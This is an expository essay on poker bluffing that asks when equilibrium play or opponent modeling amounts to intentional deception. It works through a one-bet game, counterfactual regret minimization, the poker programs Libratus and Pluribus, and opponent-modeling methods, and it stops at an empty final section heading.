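# Equilibrium Play, Opponent Modeling and the Intent to Deceive

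## The question: when does a bluff become intentional deception?

A bluff is a bet with a weak hand that wins at once only if the opponent folds, giving up the hand and the pot. Mathematicians have analyzed bluffing since the 1940s, and since 2017 computer programs have bluffed well enough to beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with no cap on bets. It is harder to settle whether a player who bluffs is deceiving on purpose, because two players can make the same bet in the same position for different reasons.

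The difference is easy to see in the one-bet game, a simplified form of poker with one decision for each player. The pot holds 1 unit. One player, the bettor, privately receives a hand that is sure to win or sure to lose, with equal chance, and then either bets 1 unit or checks (bets nothing). If the bettor checks, the better hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the other player either calls, matching the bet so that the better hand takes everything, or folds and lets the bettor take the pot.

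Suppose that Ada and Ben each play this game against Carl, draw the losing hand, and bet. Ada follows a table that a computer produced before she had heard of Carl. She bets all of her winning hands and a fixed share of her losing ones, picked at random, and this hand was one of those picked. Ben bets because he has watched Carl for an evening and seen him fold to bets far too often. In both games, Carl sees a bet of 1 and folds. Did only Ben deceive him on purpose?

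### Two routes to the same bet

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A strategy is a complete plan that gives a probability for each action in every situation the player may face. Ada's table is an equilibrium strategy. It belongs to a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, with equal probability for each option. A player could announce this plan in advance, as Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* points out, and the opponent could not use the information to gain an advantage. In every two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent, so Ada does not need to know who she is playing.

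The reason such a defensive strategy includes bluffs is less obvious. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, analyzed a simplified poker game in which each of two players receives a number between 0 and 1 as a hand, and proved that optimal play has to include bluffing. If Ada bet only her winning hands, Carl could fold to every bet, and those hands would never earn her more than the pot. Her bluffs give him a reason to call, and the sizes of the pot and the bet determine what share of her bets should be bluffs.

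Ben plays an exploitative strategy, one chosen to win the most from a particular opponent's expected mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploitative choice against somebody who always plays paper is scissors every time, while an equilibrium player would win only half of the rounds that aren't ties. The risk is that the opponent catches on and switches to rock. To play this way, Ben needs an opponent model, which is an estimate of how one opponent acts or what that opponent believes. The former professional Igor Kurganov described the process to Scientific American as improving your model of how the opponent thinks about the game. Ben may have only tallied Carl's folds, which is also an opponent model even though it includes nothing about Carl's thoughts.

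Good human players mix the two approaches. But the most successful programs for two-player no-limit hold'em contained no explicit model of the opponent, according to an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Michael Bowling, a poker researcher at the University of Alberta, saw no reason to care about an opponent's mistakes in a game where one side's loss is the other's gain. Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University conceded that programs without such a model probably win less money from weak opponents than they could.

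### What deceiving requires

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb, so a bluff that fools nobody is at most an attempt to deceive. The definition does not require a statement. Kant's example is a man who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. A bet can also deceive without a statement, although Ada and Ben have not lied to Carl, because they have told him nothing. The deceiver doesn't have to show or say anything false either. In an old joke, a traveler truthfully tells a distrustful companion that he is going to Pinsk, and the companion suspects a scheme to make him think of Minsk. If the traveler had intended this and it had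 worked, he would have deceived his companion with the truth. A poker player can do much the same by betting a strong hand in a way that looks like a bluff.

The word "intentionally" excludes cases where someone misleads another person by accident. For example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul comes away expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. Steffi has misled Paul, but many philosophers deny that she has deceived him. Others, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, allow for unintentional deception.

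*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) turned the majority view into a list of conditions for checking formal definitions. The deceiver must disbelieve a proposition, give somebody evidence for it, intend that person to believe it, and succeed. Ada and Ben both know that they hold a losing hand, and both give evidence of a strong one by betting. If Carl comes to believe that the hand is strong, both have also succeeded, so they could differ only in intention.

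Carl, however, may never form an outright belief. Fallis and Lewis observe in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that a big bet need not convince an opponent that the bettor is strong; it may only create enough doubt to make him fold. The term "misleading play" therefore does not require full belief. It means play that, whatever its cause, leaves the target with a less accurate belief than other available play would have. This comparison is close to the one in the economist Joel Sobel's definition of deception.

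An effect can also be neither accidental nor intended. Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that come to them. Nobody thinks the female plans what the male will believe, but his error is hardly an accident. Fallis and Lewis would call the flash deceptive because it misleads the male and this benefits the sender, which explains why such flashes persist. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, drop the requirement of a benefit and ask instead whether the trait has the function of causing misinformation. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, extends the functional approach to people who deceive themselves.

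A judge therefore has to distinguish between effect, function and intent. Steffi's remark had only a misleading effect. The firefly's flash has that effect and, on these accounts, also has the function of misleading. If Ben tries to make Carl believe he has a strong hand and Carl isn't fooled, Ben has the intent to mislead but doesn't achieve the effect.

### The proposed line

One answer is to draw the line between Ada and Ben. A player has deceptive intent, on this view, when they choose an act because it will make the target believe something false. Equilibrium play may mislead but lacks this intent, while exploitative play has it because the player bluffs on a prediction that the bluff will work on this particular person.

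At first, there seems to be good reason to accept this. If Carl began to call every bet, Ben would stop bluffing as soon as he noticed, because his bet depends on what he expects Carl to do. Ada would keep bluffing at the same rate, because she follows a table and a random draw. People ordinarily judge whether someone intended an effect by asking whether that person would still have acted if the effect had been impossible.

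The designers of the best-known poker programs have also described bluffing in ways that support a line between bluffing and intentional deception. Sandholm and his student Noam Brown built Libratus, which beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player hold'em in 2017. They then built Pluribus with Facebook, and *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* presents it as stronger than top professionals in the six-player game. In 2019 Brown told the BBC, as quoted in ITPro's *AI can play poker, but I’m neither shaken nor stirred*, that when the bot bluffs "it doesn't view it as deceptive or dishonest" and that bluffing is just the way to make the most money. Sandholm told Communications of the ACM that people wrongly think of bluffing as psychological, when it is "a mathematical phenomenon" that emerges from the algorithms by itself. An interview about Libratus in Fortune (2017) likewise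 explains that nobody really programmed the bluffing in, and that the algorithm for solving the game came up with a strategy that included it.

The way Pluribus works partly supports this. The program first calculates how it would act with every hand it could hold, balances those actions so that a bet reveals little about its cards, and only then carries out the action for its actual hand. According to Facebook AI (2019), it does not adapt to its opponents' observed tendencies. No step in this procedure selects a belief for a particular opponent to have. Pluribus is not a perfect match for Ada, since an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee against losing when more than two people play, and its designers aimed to beat people in practice instead. But like Ada, it does not change how it plays from one opponent to another, which is the feature that matters here.

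Neither remark fully settles whether a bluff is intentional deception. Sandholm describes where bluffs come from, but a bluff with a mathematical origin can still work through a human opponent's beliefs. Brown describes how the program views its own play, but a program with no representation of honesty could not view any bluff as honest or dishonest. The appeal to money does not help much, because a swindler also wants money and gets it by creating false beliefs. The line between bluffing and intentional deception holds only if Ada's bluff, unlike the swindler's story, was not chosen for the belief it would produce.

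### A first doubt

*Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), the announcement of Pluribus by its designers' university, includes clips of the program playing. In one caption, Pluribus makes "a massive bluff" against professionals and wins; in another, it sets a trap for them, a tactic that works on players who misjudge the situation. Press office captions are poor evidence of intent, and a fold does not by itself prove a false belief, since a careful player may fold while correctly estimating the probability of a bluff. Still, the same people who describe bluffing as mathematics have built programs whose bluffs leave some opponents wrongly believing they face a strong hand.

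The designers also repeatedly refer to the opponent's point of view. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Brown says the AI "knows" its opponents would learn to fold if it bet only good hands, and the article describes the bluff as a strategy for getting an opponent to fold. Facebook AI notes that a player's best strategy depends on how her opponents perceive her play. Some of this is loose talk about software, but the training gives it some substance. Pluribus acquired its basic strategy through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself, and the training procedure made an action more likely when it would have done better than the alternatives. Bluffs could be profitable in training only if the copies folded to some of them. On a functional account, that history might be enough to make the resulting bluffs deceptive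 without any intention.

Von Neumann, whose mathematics underlies all of these programs, does not seem to have felt a need to choose. *DeepStack* (Moravčík et al., 2017), a paper on another poker program, quotes a remark in which he mentions bluffing alongside "little tactics of deception" and asking oneself what the other man will think.

Ben's case is no clearer. He has observed only that Carl folds too often, and he may not care why. Carl may take every bet for a strong hand, in which case Ben profits from a false belief. But Carl may also judge the odds correctly and fold because he hates to lose a big pot. Ben has then exploited a weakness without deceiving anyone or needing to.

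### Four questions for a judge

Someone who has to decide whether a given bluff was intentional deception can get further by replacing the single question with four, taken in this order:

1. What produced the play: a fixed strategy, a response to this opponent, or a mixture?
2. Did the play leave the target with a false or less accurate belief?
3. Did the player aim at that effect, or did the effect only accompany a bet made for other reasons?
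4. What did the player represent about the target: something the target believed, or only a pattern in the target's actions?

How the play was produced comes first on the list because it is often the easiest thing to establish. A program leaves code and training records, and a human professional may have notes or a habit of studying with solvers, the software that approximates equilibrium play. This evidence shows which considerations could have influenced the bet, but not what Carl believed. A judge needs a standard of comparison for Carl's beliefs, since he may know that his opponents sometimes bluff. Fallis and Lewis hold that deception at the poker table should be possible even against someone who knows about it.

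If the bet did not mislead Carl, there was no deception in the traditional sense, though there may have been an attempt. A judge who cares about attempts will therefore still examine the player's aim. Wanting Carl to fold is not enough to show deceptive intent, since every bluffer gains from a fold. The player must have chosen the bet in order to give Carl a false belief, even if only as a means of making him fold.

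What a player represents limits what the player can aim at. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the capacity to represent what another agent believes, wants or expects. Behavior-reading is prediction from patterns in another agent's actions, without representing any mental state. In the one-bet game, Ben would make the same bet and win the same pot whether he relied on a notebook of fold counts or on a theory about what Carl takes his bets to mean. But if he relied only on the notebook, he didn't represent any belief of Carl's, so he could not have aimed at one, as the traditional definition requires.

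## How an equilibrium strategy comes to bluff

Following her table for the one-bet game, Ada bets half of her losing hands, a share that comes from a short calculation. Libratus and Pluribus got their bluffs from the same kind of calculation, but one too large to do by hand.

### Solving the one-bet game

We count winnings from just before Ada's decision, when the pot of 1 belongs to neither player. If she checks, she earns 1 with a winning hand and 0 with a losing one. If she bets and Carl folds, she earns 1 whatever she holds. If she bets and Carl calls, she earns 2 with a winning hand (the pot plus his bet) and loses 1 with a losing one.

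A winner never earns less from a bet than from a check, so Ada bets all of her winners. How many losers she should bet depends on Carl's payoffs. He earns 0 if he folds. If he calls, he wins 2 when she is bluffing and loses 1 when she isn't. If one bet in three is a bluff, he wins 2 once and loses 1 twice in every three calls, so calling also earns him 0 on average and he has no reason to prefer either choice. If she bluffed less often, he could gain by always folding, and if she bluffed more often, he could gain by always calling. Since Ada receives winners and losers equally often and bets every winner, one bet in three is a bluff exactly when she bets half of her losers.

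Carl's calling rate, *c*, comes from Ada's choice in the same way. A bluff wins 1 when Carl folds and loses 1 when he calls, so on average it earns (1 − *c*) − *c*, or 1 − 2*c*. At a calling rate of one half this is 0, which is also what Ada earns by checking a loser. She would gain by betting every loser if Carl called less often, and by betting none if he called more often. So the only point where neither player can gain by changing is where Ada bets half of her losers and Carl calls half of her bets. Her winners then average 1 + *c* = 1.5 and her losers 0, for an overall average of 0.75. Carl gets the remaining quarter of the pot.

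*The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, solves this game for any pot, any bet and any chance of a winning hand. With the numbers used here, its formulas give the same two halves. They also show that the mixing stops if the bettor in the one-bet game has a winner at least two thirds of the time. He can then bet every hand and Carl should always fold, because at most one bet in three is a bluff. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* has an equivalent pair of formulas, which imply that when the pot is larger relative to the bet, the bettor should bluff less and his opponent should call more.

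The equilibrium strategy earns Ada an average of 0.75 per hand, whatever the calling rate *c*. Half of her hands are winners, which earn 1 + *c* each. A quarter are bluffs, which earn 1 − 2*c* each, and the last quarter are losers that she checks, which earn nothing. Her average is therefore ½(1 + *c*) + ¼(1 − 2*c*), which equals 0.75 because the terms with *c* cancel.

| Carl's calling rate | Ada's average from winners | Ada's average from bluffs | Total |
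|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always folds) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 (always calls) | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

If Carl folds too much, he saves money when Ada has a winning hand but loses the same amount to her bluffs. Ada can't lose by ignoring his habits, but in this game she can profit from them only by departing from her equilibrium strategy and responding to the calling rate she expects.

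### What the bluffs are for

Ada's optimal strategy includes bluffs even though they earn nothing on average. If she stopped bluffing, she would still average 0.75 for as long as Carl went on calling half of her bets. Once he found out, though, he would fold to every bet and her average would drop to 0.5. The bluffs are worth 0.25 a hand to her because, while she makes them, Carl can't fold every time without giving up some pots he would have won by calling.

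Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave two motives for bluffing in their 1944 book: a player may want to seem strong when weak, or to seem weak when strong. In the one-bet game, Ada acts on the first motive when she bets a loser. She wins the pot of 1 if Carl folds and loses 1 if he calls. At equilibrium he does each equally often, so these bets gain her nothing on average. The whole gain from bluffing comes from the second motive. Ada averages 1.5 with a winner, instead of the 1 she would get if Carl assumed that every bet was strong. Neither result depends on deceiving Carl, though both motives concern a false impression. The payoffs are the same if he has read Ada's table and knows that exactly one bet in three is a bluff.

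Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, trace the mathematical study of poker back to a chapter that Émile Borel published in 1938. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern model, as Norman describes it in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, the first player bets the high and low hands and checks those in between. The player always bets a given low hand, so no random draw is needed. Ada needs one because her losing hands are all alike. Norman shows that the older solution fails once the bettor can choose among many bet sizes, and offers a corrected one in which the bettor bluffs with the low hands only some of the time, as Ada does.

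Six years after the book, the mathematician Harold Kuhn was still answering the objection that bluffing is psychological. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, he observed that people generally thought its psychological aspects put poker beyond the reach of mathematics, whereas the game plainly falls within the theory of games. The amount of computation required stood in the way of a complete analysis.

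### How regret produces a bluff

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many to solve by algebra or for a computer to visit even once. The programs that play it well rely on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play method that Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). Brown and Sandholm (2019) report that every competitive hold'em program of at least the previous six years had computed its strategy with a variant of CFR.

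The method works in rounds. For every action at every decision point, the program keeps a running total called regret. After each round, it calculates what the action would have earned against the other copy's current strategy, subtracts what its own current strategy earned at that point, and multiplies the difference by the probability that chance and the other player would bring the game there. It adds the result to the total. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to that regret. If no action has positive regret, it gives every action the same probability. "Counterfactual" refers to the actions not taken, which the program can evaluate because it has access to both copies' strategies.

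The one-bet game is small enough to run this by hand. In round 1 both copies choose at random everywhere, so the bettor bets half of its winners and half of its losers. Here is what happens to the losing hands:

| Round | Share of losers bet | Calling rate | Average result of a bluff | Regret for betting, after the round | Regret for checking, after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
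| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.08 |

Half of the bets in round 1 are bluffs, which makes calling profitable, so the caller calls every bet in round 2. Bluffs now lose, so the bettor stops bluffing in round 3. But calling a bettor who never bluffs also loses, and by round 5 the caller folds every time.

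The update after round 6 makes the bettor bluff again. Before that round, the regrets for a losing hand are 0 for betting and 0.25 for checking, so the bettor checks and earns 0. A bet would have earned 1, because the caller folds to every bet. That difference of 1 is multiplied by the one-half chance of holding a losing hand, which adds 0.5 to the regret for betting. The regret for checking stays at 0.25. In round 7 the bettor therefore bets 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, of its losing hands.

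The procedure contains payoffs, probabilities and a way to update them, but no instruction to bluff. It would treat a fold like any other event that changes a payoff. Still, it started bluffing again because the other copy had started to fold.

Two thirds is too many, so the caller will eventually begin to call again. The current strategies can keep swinging like this for a long time, but the average of each player's strategies over all the rounds approaches equilibrium, as Zinkevich and colleagues proved for two-player zero-sum games. In the one-bet game, the averages move toward betting half of the losers and calling half of the bets. Their bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller.

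Zinkevich and colleagues tried the method on hold'em with fixed bet sizes, grouping similar hands to reduce the game to about 1.6 trillion states. They ran two billion rounds in under two weeks on four processors. They measured the strategy's exploitability, meaning how much more it can lose than an equilibrium strategy can to an opponent who counters it perfectly. Within the simplified game it was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths.

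The swings in the table also show why a program has to compute probabilities and can't just look for the best move. In the *Noam Brown* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brown explained that a bluff by someone known never to bluff is very likely to work, while a habitual bluffer gets called. The value of a bluff therefore depends on how often the player bluffs, whereas a good chess opening stays good however often somebody plays it.

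### What Libratus and Pluribus used

Libratus had three parts (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). The first used a faster form of CFR to compute a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game that treats similar hands and similar bet sizes as the same. The second worked out a more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand while the hand was in progress. The third filled gaps in the blueprint overnight. The program used no records of human play or knowledge from poker experts.

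The program also did not use most of what a human player would watch for. Its designers, Sandholm and Brown (2017), said in *Science AMA Series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, that it "doesn't look at statistics of its opponent" and that it never looked at the opponents' cards, even after the players had revealed them. It did not use how long an opponent took to decide, although the humans were free to time the program.

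Brown and Sandholm are a little more careful in their scientific paper, where they write that, to a first approximation, Libratus did not exploit its opponents. But each day it analyzed which opening bet sizes the four professionals, taken together, had used most, and chose some of these for the overnight work. Until then it had been rounding unfamiliar bets to the nearest size it knew, which left small errors for the humans to find. It then computed equilibrium strategies for the new sizes, meant to hold up against anybody. Brown and Sandholm concede that one variant of the procedure was riskier and could count as exploitative, and Libratus used it only against opponents who chose the new size most of the time. So Libratus did collect one kind of statistic about its opponents, but used it to find gaps in its own strategy, not to work out whether a given professional folded too much.

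Professionals usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus could bet up to twenty times the pot, an option the team added at the last minute. Brown recalled on the podcast that they had not expected the program to use such bets, and at first wondered whether something was wrong when it did. The one-bet game suggests why nothing was wrong. If Ada could bet 20 units into the pot of 1, then by the same two calculations she would bluff with about 95% of her losing hands, nearly half of her bets would be bluffs, and Carl would call only one time in 21. Her average would rise from 0.75 to about 0.98.

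The professionals lost to Libratus by 147 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand, even though its play was not aimed at exploiting them. Hold'em differs in this from the one-bet game, where Ada's average never changes. Brown and Sandholm point out that in complicated games it may be hard just to break even against an equilibrium strategy, and an opponent who makes mistakes loses to it on average. Plaat (2020) adds in *Learning to Play* that CFR does not, however, exploit imperfect play the way a human would.

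Pluribus also began with a blueprint from self-play. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. CFR does not guarantee an equilibrium with six players, but it again produced a fixed strategy. In one experiment, one professional played against five copies of the program. The copies could not deliberately gang up on the human because none of them had information about who was in the other seats.

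Self-play also led Pluribus to follow conventional wisdom on one point and depart from it on another. Early in training, it often entered a hand by calling the big blind instead of raising, which professionals consider weak from most seats, but it gradually stopped doing so. It kept the donk bet, in which a player who has just called a bet opens the next betting round with a bet. This is usually considered a mistake, but Brown and Sandholm report that Pluribus does it far more often than professionals do.

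### Where an opponent still enters

Neither program had a model of the particular person it was playing, but both still included an opponent in their calculations. The kind of opponent matters for the later questions.

In Ada's case, the opponent is a caller who would punish any other share of bluffs. Brown similarly said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his programs were designed to maximize expected winnings against an opponent assumed to play optimally. Such an opponent has no habits or weaknesses and is the same in every match. In practice, maximizing winnings this way meant putting people into difficult spots.

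The assumption shaped how Libratus refined its strategy during a hand. Some earlier programs had assumed at this stage that the opponent was following the precomputed blueprint, and an opponent could beat them by playing differently. Libratus instead set up an enlarged game in which an imaginary opponent receives a random hand and can either play on against the new strategy or take a fixed payoff equal to the blueprint's estimate of what that hand is worth. Solving this game gives a strategy that leaves the opponent little or nothing to gain by playing on, whatever the hand. Pluribus looked only a few moves ahead and assumed that every player might then continue with the blueprint or with one of three versions of it, which leaned toward folding, calling or raising. The version that leaned toward folding resembles Carl, who folds too much. But Pluribus considered that possibility for every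 opponent, to keep its own play from becoming lopsided, and it never estimated which version a real opponent resembled.

The programs also account for an opponent through probabilities over hidden cards. Pluribus held only one of the 1,326 possible two-card hands in hold'em, but it tracked how likely it would have been to reach the current position with each of them, given its own strategy. *DeepStack* describes this tracking most explicitly. After each of its own actions, the program revised the probabilities of the hands it could be holding using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It did not change them after an opponent's action. It kept no probabilities for the opponent's hand, only a record of how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand.

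A program can see its own cards, so it doesn't need these probabilities to know what it holds. They describe its hand from the opponent's position. In the one-bet game, after Ada bets, the probability that she holds a loser is one third for anyone who knows her table but can't see her hand. An equilibrium calculation therefore contains something very close to an opponent's belief, although it is the belief of an ideal observer and may be nothing like what Carl thinks. Whether a program that includes this belief in its calculation is also aiming to produce it is a separate question.

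### Two learners in a smaller game

Programs that learn by a different method also bluff. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, compared a CFR agent with a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that estimates from experience how much each action will earn and, once trained, picks the one with the highest estimate. Leduc hold'em is a small form of poker for research. Each player gets one private card and bets, then one public card appears and they bet again. A pair beats any single card. The usual deck has six cards, but the study used a full 52-card deck. The two agents played each other 100,000 times in training and another 100,000 times in evaluation.

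The researchers used two detectors to count bluffs. The simpler one recorded an attempted bluff whenever an agent raised with a card below a ten and no pair. The other was based on a definition that requires the hand to be weaker than an observer would expect from the action, and the action to earn more than checking or calling would. Instead of an observer's actual beliefs, it used the average strength of the hands with which agents had raised in that situation. Both detectors counted a bluff as successful if the other agent folded.

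Both agents bluffed, and the CFR agent attempted more bluffs than the DQN agent by either count. Success rates were close:

| Agent | Success rate, simple detector | Success rate, statistical detector |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | 36% | 37% |
| DQN | 34% | 39% |

Začiragić and colleagues attribute the difference in bluff attempts to how each agent learns. CFR has to bluff sometimes to remain unpredictable, while DQN bluffs only when it estimates that raising is the better action. They conclude that bluffing arises from the game rather than the algorithm.

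That conclusion fits the one-bet game, but the experiment is weaker support for it than it seems. The simple detector counts raises as bluffs too readily. By its count, the CFR agent's attempts peaked at sevens to nines, but a nine beats more than half of the other ranks, so a player who raises with one before the public card appears often has the better hand. The success rates depend as much on how readily the other agent folded as on the bluffs themselves. The CFR agent was also not a clean example of equilibrium play, because the researchers had altered the method so that it trained against the DQN agent instead of a copy of itself, and they acknowledge that 100,000 games were too few to reach equilibrium. Some of its bluffs may have been responses to this one opponent, which would make the agent a mixture of Ada and Ben.

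The DQN result is easier to interpret. That agent did not calculate an equilibrium and had no built-in concept of deception, but it learned to raise with weak cards because such raises sometimes won. An observer could not have identified the agent from a single raise. The agents differed in how often they bluffed and with which cards, which became visible only over many thousands of games.

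## How a model of the opponent changes the bluff

Ada bluffs with half of her losing hands no matter whom she plays. Ben first estimates Carl's calling rate, *c*. A bluff earns 1 − 2*c* on average, so Ben's best response is to bet every losing hand if *c* is below one half and none if it is above. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player.

### More bluffs, or none

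Suppose Carl calls 30% of bets. Ben's winning hands then earn 1.3 on average and his bluffs earn 0.4, so he averages 0.85 by betting every hand. If Carl calls 80% of bets, winning hands earn 1.8 on average and a bluff would lose 0.6, so Ben bets only his winning hands and averages 0.9. Ada averages 0.75 in both cases.

| Share of losing hands bet | Average if Carl calls 30% | Average if Carl calls 80% | Lowest average at any calling rate |
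|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 50% (Ada) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.675 | 0.625 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A third of Ada's bets are bluffs. Half of Ben's bets are bluffs when Carl folds too much, and none are when Carl calls too much. In the second case, anyone who knew Ben's strategy could always work out Ben's hand from his action. Ben exploits Carl there by misleading him less than Ada would.

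Exploitation and deception can therefore come apart. A judge who has shown that a player exploits opponents hasn't yet shown that the player deceives them. Carl may be calling so often because he wrongly thinks that Ben bluffs a lot, and Ben does profit from that error. But he didn't cause it by bluffing, and every call shows Carl another winning hand, which is evidence against it. (It would be different if Ben had bluffed early in the evening to plant the idea.)

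### What a wrong model costs

Ben earns his 0.85 only while Carl keeps folding. If Carl starts calling every bet, a bettor who bluffs with every loser averages 0.5, which is 0.25 less than Ada's guaranteed average. That difference is the strategy's exploitability. Never bluffing is just as exploitable, because Carl can fold to every bet.

The risk is this large even when Ben has almost nothing to gain. If Carl calls 49% of bets, Ben's best response is still to bluff with every losing hand, although this earns only 0.005 more per hand than Ada's strategy.

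Ben can compromise by bluffing with 75% of his losers. He then averages 0.80 if Carl calls 30% of bets, and 0.625 at worst, so he gets half of the extra profit for half of the risk. He could also choose 60% or 90%, since a player can choose any point between equilibrium play and full exploitation.

Some recent poker players are explicitly instructed or built to move along this scale. In *Game Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which language models play each other, the models are told to follow an equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's tendencies. The program in Li's *CEO-Poker* (2026) has a controller that shifts weight between a cautious policy and an exploitative one. The program did not beat Slumbot, a strong near-equilibrium program, but it won far more than Slumbot did from clearly weak opponents. When a player like this bluffs, a judge can only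 say how much the bluff was a response to the opponent.

### Estimating how an opponent plays

In the one-bet game, Ben can estimate Carl's calling rate by counting. If Carl has called 30 of the last 100 bets, Ben's estimate is 30%. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, did the same on a large scale for two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They typically recorded a poker program over 5 million hands, counted how often it took each action in each type of situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies. To observe the program in as many situations as possible, they had it play an opponent that called and raised at random.

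Johanson and colleagues knew which cards the program held in every hand. Real players don't see their opponents' cards in every hand, which makes counting much harder, as Ganzfried (2025) explains in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*. When a player folds, an observer doesn't learn which cards the player held.

Ben avoids this problem because Carl has no private cards in the one-bet game. It is harder for Carl to estimate how often Ben bluffs, because he sees Ben's hand only when he calls. If Carl calls 30% of bets, he misses the evidence from the other 70%. Folding that often makes him a good target for bluffs and slow to find out about them.

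Small samples are another difficulty. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, dealt with it by starting from an equilibrium strategy and adjusting it. At each point in the game, their program acts as if it had already seen the opponent make *N* decisions at equilibrium frequencies, and then adds its real observations. For Carl, the calculation would be:

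estimated calling rate = (*N* × equilibrium calling rate + calls seen) / (*N* + bets seen)

Ganzfried and Sandholm set *N* to 5, so five real observations count as much as the starting assumption, which in the one-bet game is the equilibrium calling rate of one half. After a single fold by Carl, the estimate is 0.42, where a raw count would give 0. The estimate is 0.37 after three calls in ten bets and 0.31 after 30 calls in 100.

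The program also has to guess which hands produce the frequencies. Suppose an equilibrium player would raise with half of all hands in some position, but this opponent raises only 30% of the time. The program assumes these are the opponent's best hands, so it starts from the equilibrium strategy and removes the weakest raising hands until the raising frequency is 30%. It then computes a best response to the completed model, and repeats the whole procedure every 50 hands.

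For the first 1,000 hands of a match, the program plays a near-equilibrium strategy and only collects observations. The one-bet game shows why this delay is useful. After one fold, even a cautious estimate of the opponent's calling frequency, 0.42, is below one half, so the best response is already to bluff with every losing hand.

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested the method in fixed-bet hold'em, in matches of 3,000 hands that the players then replayed with their positions switched. These are some of the results, in small bets won per hand:

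| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Program with opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Always raises | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| GUS2 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| Tommybot | 0.55 | 1.05 |

The last three opponents had entered computer poker competitions in 2008 and 2009. Ganzfried and Sandholm chose them because they had done worst there, so the results show how much a program can win by modeling weak opponents, not typical ones.

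One hand from the experiments shows how such a model can lead to a bad bluff. Six hands after the program began to exploit the opponent that always raises, it reached the last round of betting with nothing better than a ten. It raised because its model predicted that the opponent would fold most weak hands. But the program had hardly any observations of this opponent facing raises so late in a hand, so the prediction came almost entirely from the equilibrium strategy it had started with. The opponent kept raising, and the program lost a significant amount.

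Other programs try to identify which of several types an opponent belongs to. In a method Ganzfried analyzes, a program lists a few complete strategies before the match, updates the probability of each as it observes the opponent, and responds to their weighted average. The method has worked well in experiments, but Ganzfried proves that it can settle on a wrong model no matter how long the match lasts.

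In Ganzfried's rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent plays each option a third of the time. The program has three candidate strategies, and their average exactly matches the opponent's play. But one of them, which plays rock 20% of the time and the other options 40% each, fits the observations better than the other two, so over time the program gives it all of the weight. Ganzfried's own method searches all possible strategies instead of a short list. If the opponent's strategy doesn't change, the method converges on it under standard assumptions, including enough observations of every part of the game.

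Ganzfried and Sun (2016) recommend keeping a probability distribution over the opponent's possible strategies, because any single estimate is very unlikely to be exactly right. The distribution describes what Ben knows more fully, but it doesn't by itself make him more careful. As Ganzfried points out, a strategy's expected payoff against a distribution equals its payoff against the average of that distribution. If Ben thinks Carl is equally likely to call 10% or 50% of bets, he should respond as if Carl called 30%, and bluff with every losing hand. He has a reason to hold back only if he also worries that Carl will change his play or that the whole model is wrong.

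### Exploiting an opponent safely

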